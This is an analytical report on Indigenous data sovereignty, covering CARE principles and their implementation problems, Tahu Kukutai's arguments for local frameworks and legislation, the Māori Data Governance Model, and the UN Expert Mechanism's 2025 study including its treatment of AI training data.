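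Curators often can't tell which people to approach because the records don't identify them. The New York Botanical Garden holds more than 20,000 plant specimens collected in Australia since the start of colonisation. Their metadata include the species and the collector but not whose Country (the Aboriginal term for a people's ancestral land) the plants came from. An Aboriginal-led project with the Garden, described at SciDataCon, tested ways of using location data to propose the First Nation or Nations for each record. The team hopes this will eventually reconnect the specimens with those nations. So far the project is a trial of a method, and identifying a nation is only the first step towards giving it any say.

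The problem grows with the size of the collection. O'Brien and colleagues count roughly 5,000 Indigenous Peoples and more than 3,000 data repositories, so if every people consulted every repository there would be some 15 million conversations. A single global satellite dataset covers all of these peoples' lands. ESIP members also worried that the definition of Indigenous data was broad enough to include the daily weather. The group agreed that it was, but said that access to weather data matters more than control over them. A community needs forecasts in its own language that load on a slow connection, and nobody has to ask its permission to record the temperature. This sensible distinction would spare repositories much pointless consultation, but it doesn't help with a satellite image detailed enough to show a sacred site.

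Most repositories could not carry out most of the 47 activities within their current budgets, according to O'Brien and colleagues, and many have little or no money for outreach. The work also strains communities, since requests for advice have already overloaded the Collaboratory and similar groups.

*The Challenges of Implementing and Operationalising the CARE Principles* (2026) makes the same complaint from Britain. It shares its title and much of its argument with an October 2025 talk by Blanka Matkovic, a data specialist at the British Library. The paper names infrastructure, skills, funding and metadata as the main obstacles, and concludes that CARE needs "significant financial and human resources". Its British evidence, gathered in autumn 2025, comes from members of the UK consortium of DataCite, which registers permanent identifiers for datasets, and from guest speakers at webinars.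 These people know the institutional obstacles well but are less able to report what Indigenous communities gain or lose, and most of the communities concerned live far from Britain.

### The implementers' replies

CARE's supporters mostly accept these complaints about practice. They answer the charge of vagueness by saying that CARE was always meant to be general. In their 2025 communiqué, Kukutai and fourteen other GIDA members described the principles as "high-level guidance" and a minimum standard, and told institutions to use a people's own rules wherever these exist. This is a fair answer for a repository that works with one nation, especially if that nation has published a protocol. But it adds work for a repository with data from hundreds of peoples, which would have to find and follow hundreds of sets of rules.

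O'Brien and colleagues suggest a more modest start. A repository can compare the locations in its datasets with a map of Indigenous lands, then publicly disclose what it holds with a Local Contexts Notice that invites communities to contact it. They advise against expensive upgrades until a community asks for them. To deal with scale, they propose that groups of repositories negotiate with consortia of Indigenous Peoples. They knew of no joint body that had written guidelines for global datasets, but an ocean data network under UNESCO was building a prototype with Local Contexts to alert its partners when they may hold data that need a CARE review.

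The CARE Data Maturity Model is CARE supporters' main response to organisations that endorse the principles but do little. Members of the RDA's Indigenous data group planned it with the developers of a similar model for FAIR. It consists of criteria and indicators (measurable actions) for judging an organisation's or project's policies, practices, relationships and data infrastructure. An organisation would assess itself repeatedly to see where it had improved. GIDA also recommends the model to communities without their own data rules, as a basis for telling outsiders what to do.

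In October 2025 the model's developers were still asking for comments on the indicators and on how to turn them into a web tool. Some indicators should be easy to measure, such as whether a repository has a procedure for contacting communities. Relationships are harder to measure, because an organisation can count its meetings but only the community can judge whether it trusts the organisation. Institutions that score themselves without asking communities could get high scores for good paperwork.

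A deeper disagreement concerns old data. Yadav (2025), the participant whose question about ownership in the Taiwanese projects went unanswered, argues in *When CARE Meets Reality* that nobody can retrofit CARE onto systems that institutions didn't design with communities. GIDA's communiqué says that CARE should apply to past data as well as new projects. Yadav is right that a new metadata field can't supply consent that nobody sought. But most Indigenous data are already in such systems, and leaving them alone would exempt the institutions that took the most data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that repositories negotiate agreements after the fact, or return the data if the community wants that. Either remedy would give the community a decision it did not have before, though it would not undo the original collection.

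## Kukutai's case for local standards and law beyond CARE

Institutions adopt CARE voluntarily and can drop it. Kukutai supports the principles, but she also wants each people to write its own rules and wants laws that require governments and companies to follow them.

### Why she wants more than principles

Kukutai set out part of this case in *Indigenous data sovereignty—A new take on an old theme*, a short article published in *Science* in December 2023. She knew of few regulatory mechanisms that let Indigenous Peoples directly control and benefit from their information. Canada compared well with New Zealand. Its federal government had invested considerably in a strategy for regional First Nations information centres. First Nations could also use a Canadian statute on UNDRIP to hold the government to account, while Māori had no such statute.

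A year later, Kukutai (2024) described the gaps in New Zealand law in *Indigenous Data Sovereignty and Indigenous Data Governance*, a paper for a UN expert seminar in Chiang Mai, Thailand. She wrote that the Privacy Act 2020 protects identifiable individuals and has no clause on Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the country's founding treaty between Māori and the Crown. A tribe therefore has few legal grounds to object if an agency discloses the tribe's genealogies. The Data and Statistics Act 2022 is better because it recognises the Crown's responsibility to give effect to the treaty's principles, but it does not specify who owns Māori data. No statute treats Māori data as a *taonga* (treasure) over which Māori hold collective rights.

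Because of these gaps, she argues that states must protect Indigenous data sovereignty through "bespoke laws, policies and frameworks". She wants governments, companies and civil society groups to implement Indigenous governance frameworks where these already exist. For countries that have none, she recommends CARE as a step towards approaches that suit local conditions.

She also distinguishes sovereignty, which only Indigenous Peoples can realise, from governance, which anyone holding their data can practise. A museum that follows CARE perfectly has improved its governance, but the people whose recordings it keeps may still depend on its goodwill.

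Near the end of the *Science* article, Kukutai suggested that "bottom-up collective action and innovation" might achieve more than regulation from above. The 2024 paper emphasizes law more, probably in part because she was writing for a UN body that advises states. The two positions are reasonably compatible. Communities can build their own archives and software without a new law, but they will probably need one to change what a ministry does with data it already holds.

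### The Māori Data Governance Model

Kukutai's main example of a local framework is one she helped to write, *Māori Data Governance Model* (Kukutai, Campbell-Kamariera and colleagues, 2023). It sets out how the whole New Zealand public service should govern Māori data. It was published by Te Kāhui Raraunga, a charitable trust that runs data projects for the Data Iwi Leaders Group, part of a national forum of iwi (tribal) chairs.

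The Model grew out of Mana Ōrite ("equal authority"), a relationship agreement between the iwi leaders' group and Stats NZ. According to data.govt.nz, the government's data website, the iwi leaders assembled a group of Māori experts and Stats NZ assembled officials from key agencies. Part of the aim was for iwi and the Crown to create a model together. The published document has seven authors and presents the Model as the work of Māori data experts, while the officials appear in the acknowledgements for their feedback. The Crown helped start the work but is not an author, which may be one reason agencies have felt free to treat the Model as advice.

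Kukutai and colleagues argue that Māori are more likely than other groups to deal with government agencies, so they appear in more government datasets. But these datasets often lack the information Māori organisations need for their own planning, and cost and technical barriers make them hard to use.

The Model has eight *pou*, or pillars:

1. Data capacities and workforce development
2. Data infrastructure
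3. Data collection
4. Data protection
5. Data access, sharing and repatriation
6. Data use and reuse
7. Data quality and system integrity
8. Data classification

Each pillar has directives, and agencies can use the Model to assess their own progress. Under the Model, agencies should stop storing Māori data overseas, adopt anti-racist data practices and return data to the groups with collective rights in them. When they collect new data, they should prioritise what Māori want to know and obtain free, prior and informed consent. They should also invest in Māori data leadership and in infrastructure spread across many places instead of one central store. A Chief Māori Data Steward would support the work across government.

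The Model is much more specific than CARE. Under CARE's principle of authority to control, Indigenous Peoples have a right to lead decisions about their data, but CARE does not specify which post a government should create or where it should put its servers. The Model can do so because it was written for one public service under one treaty. It also calls for investment in a data system outside the public sector, so that tribes would not have to rely on agencies to look after tribal data.

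Implementation has been slow. In 2023 Kukutai wrote that agencies had yet to implement the Model fully, and that without legislation they might do little to change poor practices. By December 2024 a growing number had included some aspect of Māori data governance in their organisational documents, but she saw no meaningful shift of authority to Māori. For example, the foreign ministry's *Māori Data Governance Strategy* (2024) goes beyond a statement of support by including a framework, a governance group and a roadmap, but this doesn't show that Māori outside the ministry now control any of its data.

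Agencies may also lack the basic skills, and an agency that doesn't know what data it holds will struggle to return any of it. Kukutai and colleagues cited the Auditor-General's 2018 finding that the public sector had weaknesses in people, processes and technology, and judged that few organisations could manage data as a strategic asset.

In December 2025 Kukutai told the Waitangi Tribunal that the Crown must "move with urgency" to facilitate and resource Māori data governance. She named the Model as something the Crown could use, and pointed to its recognition by the UN Development Programme and Payments NZ, a payments industry body. Despite this recognition, her appeal suggests that the Model was still largely guidance, rather than implemented practice, at the start of 2026.

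### Her influence on the UN study

The Chiang Mai seminar fed into a study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, a group of independent experts who advise the Human Rights Council. The group issued a draft, *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data*, in May 2025. The final version, document A/HRC/60/66, is dated 6 August 2025 and has formal advice to states attached.

In her paper, Kukutai describes the right to data sovereignty and governance as an expression of inherent sovereignty and self-determination, a "critical enabler" of collective wellbeing and sustainable development, and "a tool to counter ongoing dispossession and discrimination". The draft's second paragraph repeats this almost word for word and cites her presentation. The sentence and the citation are also in *Derecho de los Pueblos Indígenas a los datos*, the Spanish text of the final version. The definition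 of Indigenous data in the same paragraph comes from an earlier UN report on privacy. The Mechanism also credits her for the distinction between sovereignty and governance, and for the list of what data governance covers.

Four items in the advice closely follow her recommendations. Two concern bespoke laws and the duty of data holders to practise Indigenous data governance, and the other two concern CARE and existing local frameworks. The main change is in tone, since the English draft uses "should" where Kukutai wrote "must".

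A separate paragraph of the English draft presents CARE as an example of the frameworks that have become "critical standards" for the ethical use of Indigenous data, and the final version keeps this endorsement. The Mechanism also gives CARE a slightly larger role than Kukutai did. It advises states, civil society and companies to implement CARE in all data activities involving Indigenous Peoples, whether or not a local framework exists.

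The study is not legally binding. A revised draft of the UN Human Rights Council's *Human rights and Indigenous Peoples* (2025), dated 6 October 2025, would have the Council take note of the study and encourage states to "consider implementing" its advice. Even if adopted, this wording would leave the decision to each government. The draft's 23 named sponsors included Australia and Canada but not New Zealand.

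The study still gives advocates an official text to cite. Kukutai quoted it in her Tribunal evidence, including its statement that the right to data is "a fundamental human right for Indigenous Peoples". The study does not cite her for that statement, but it draws on her paper so much that it is only partly independent support for her position.

### Artificial intelligence

Kukutai listed "deductive and generative" artificial intelligence among the things Indigenous data governance covers, and the UN experts adopted the phrase. On this view, training a language model on a people's recordings uses their data and raises the same questions of consent and control as taking a census.

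Her main example is Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster that the tribes of New Zealand's far north set up more than 30 years ago. It built its own speech-to-text system to transcribe hundreds of hours of Māori from elders and other speakers. It also made Rongo, an app that helps people pronounce Māori. Under Rongo's Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) Licence, Te Hiku promises to use only the data that users agree to share, and to use it only to revitalise the language in ways that respect cultural protocols.

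This is the kind of action from below that Kukutai praised in *Science*, but it shows why she also wants law. Te Hiku has accused OpenAI and Lionbridge, a language services company, of misappropriating Māori language data. A licence can govern what Te Hiku and its users do, but it offers little protection against a company that gathers recordings elsewhere and never accepts the terms.

The UN experts said AI could help preserve languages and oral histories, but warned that existing data have often excluded or stereotyped Indigenous Peoples. Citing Kukutai's presentation, they reported that facial recognition systems in New Zealand supermarkets had already misidentified Māori. They also used her Te Hiku example, but got it slightly wrong. They described radio stations uploading content to a language-processing tool, whereas in her paper the stations use a separate media app.

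The draft called for "strict regulations" requiring AI systems to recognise Indigenous data. The Mechanism dropped that sentence from the AI chapter of the final version but kept the advice to hold AI producers and users accountable when they violate intellectual property rights. It also added a demand that states, museums, archives and universities return Indigenous data they had acquired in the past.

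In New Zealand, Te Kāhui Raraunga has since added an AI framework to the Model. RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* reports that the trust wants one AI policy for all of government, an independent monitoring body and a public register of the algorithms that agencies use. The register would at least let Māori learn which systems to ask about.

### CARE as a minimum

*CARE Directs Us Home* gives GIDA's reasons for preferring local rules. The communiqué describes CARE as a minimum standard and lists Kukutai last among its authors. Its suggested citation gives 2024 as the year, but the Native Nations Institute dates the release to 31 July 2025. The later date must be right, because the text refers to the six years since CARE's publication and cites a 2025 article.

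The communiqué argues that local rules make an institution accountable to specific rights-holders. A university that adopts the Karuk Tribe's research policy has to answer to the Karuk Tribe, whereas a promise to follow CARE is made to nobody in particular. An attached list gives examples of such rules from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States, Asia and Sápmi, the Sámi homeland in northern Europe.

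Kukutai's paper, the UN advice and the communiqué all put CARE and local rules together, but not in quite the same way.

| | Where a local framework exists | Where none exists |
|---|---|---|
| Kukutai's 2024 paper | Implement it | Adopt CARE while moving towards a local approach |
| UN advice of 2025 | Implement it, and CARE as well | Use CARE as the baseline |
| GIDA communiqué of 2025 | Give it priority, with CARE as the minimum | Communities can use CARE to write specific guidance |

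The difference would matter if a people's own rules required less than CARE does. An outside body that enforced CARE anyway would override the people it meant to protect. The communiqué does not address this case, but it generally favors local rules, which suggests that the people's choice should prevail.

The communiqué also notes interest in using CARE beyond Indigenous data. It cites work by Veronika Lipphardt and colleagues on genetic research with Roma people in Europe, and a proposal by Yana Suchikova and Serhii Nazarovets to extend CARE to vulnerable communities in wartime and humanitarian crises. It neither endorses nor rejects these extensions. Kukutai said in *Science* that many of the values behind Indigenous data sovereignty have wider relevance.

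Collective benefit and ethics should transfer easily to such groups. Authority to control is harder to transfer because it assumes a people with inherent rights and a body that can decide for them. Residents of a bombed city may urgently need protection from careless use of their data, but they may have no shared institution that can give or refuse consent. Applying CARE to them could mean dropping authority to control, its most demanding principle, without acknowledging it.

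### Objections and replies

A global standard like CARE may displace local ones. A busy data manager would rather learn CARE's four principles than look up each people's protocols, and the UN advice to implement CARE everywhere could encourage this. GIDA's preference for local rules partly answers this concern, and some evidence suggests that CARE can help produce them. In 2024 the Saami Council adopted principles on Sámi ownership of and access to data, which the UN experts describe as based on CARE. Kukutai recommends this progression from global principles to local ones, although one case can't show how often it happens.

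Kukutai largely accepts that voluntary principles bind no one, which is why she asks for legislation. But laws can also fall short. The Data and Statistics Act mentions the Treaty of Waitangi but leaves ownership unsettled. A 2024 World Intellectual Property Organization treaty obliges its parties to make patent applicants disclose the source of genetic resources and associated traditional knowledge. The UN experts welcomed it but noted in their draft that it had no provision on sharing benefits. How much a law helps therefore depends largely on whether it lets Indigenous Peoples make decisions or only requires others to consider their interests.

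Critics may worry more about the rights of the individual. Te Mana Raraunga's principles state that in some contexts "collective Māori rights will prevail over those of individuals", which Kukutai describes as a step beyond CARE. A Māori patient might want to give her DNA to a study that her tribe opposes. Kukutai replies that some data are collective by nature, including genomic data, tribal data and traditional knowledge. Her argument is persuasive for DNA, since the patient's sample also reveals information about her relatives. Kukutai and colleagues also define Māori data governance as control by Māori "as collectives and as individuals". But neither text gives a test for when the collective should prevail, and a law would need one, along with some means of appeal.

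Communities may also disagree over who decides. Kukutai belongs to four tribes, so a dataset that includes her could concern all of them. Disagreement can have other sources too, and the UN advice treats Indigenous women's control of their data as a separate concern. Distributed infrastructure, which the Model favours, helps because each tribe can hold its own data without waiting for national agreement. Te Kāhui Raraunga is piloting a storage network of this kind. Shared records are harder to divide, and a single Chief Māori Data Steward could not settle every competing claim.

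Official statisticians have reasons to accept Māori influence but refuse full control. A census must cover everyone on comparable terms, and its totals would be much less useful if each tribe could withdraw its members' records. New Zealand law already reflects something like this compromise. Kukutai says the 2022 Act and the Mana Ōrite agreement give Māori "opportunities to influence" statistics, but she holds that Indigenous Peoples must be "the decision-makers" on access and use. The UN experts leave room for compromise, since they accept that rights over data cannot apply uniformly to every kind of data or data holder.

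Kukutai accepts official counting. She told the Tribunal that only 45 per cent of census-taking countries with Indigenous populations identified them in the 2010 census round, and she called the most serious omissions "statistical erasure". Her evidence concerned Māori women, who are often invisible because New Zealand agencies publish figures by sex or by ethnicity but not by both. She wanted Māori to govern how agencies produce and share combined figures, and did not ask the Crown to break down every dataset and open the results to anyone.

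One practical answer is to let tribes collect some of the data. Te Kāhui Raraunga piloted tribal data collection as part of the 2023 census, and the UN experts advise that state and Indigenous data systems should complement each other. Statisticians could keep a common set of questions and methods while tribes gathered and held further data. But the state would still hold the census records, so it and the tribes would have to agree on who may link those records to other government files.
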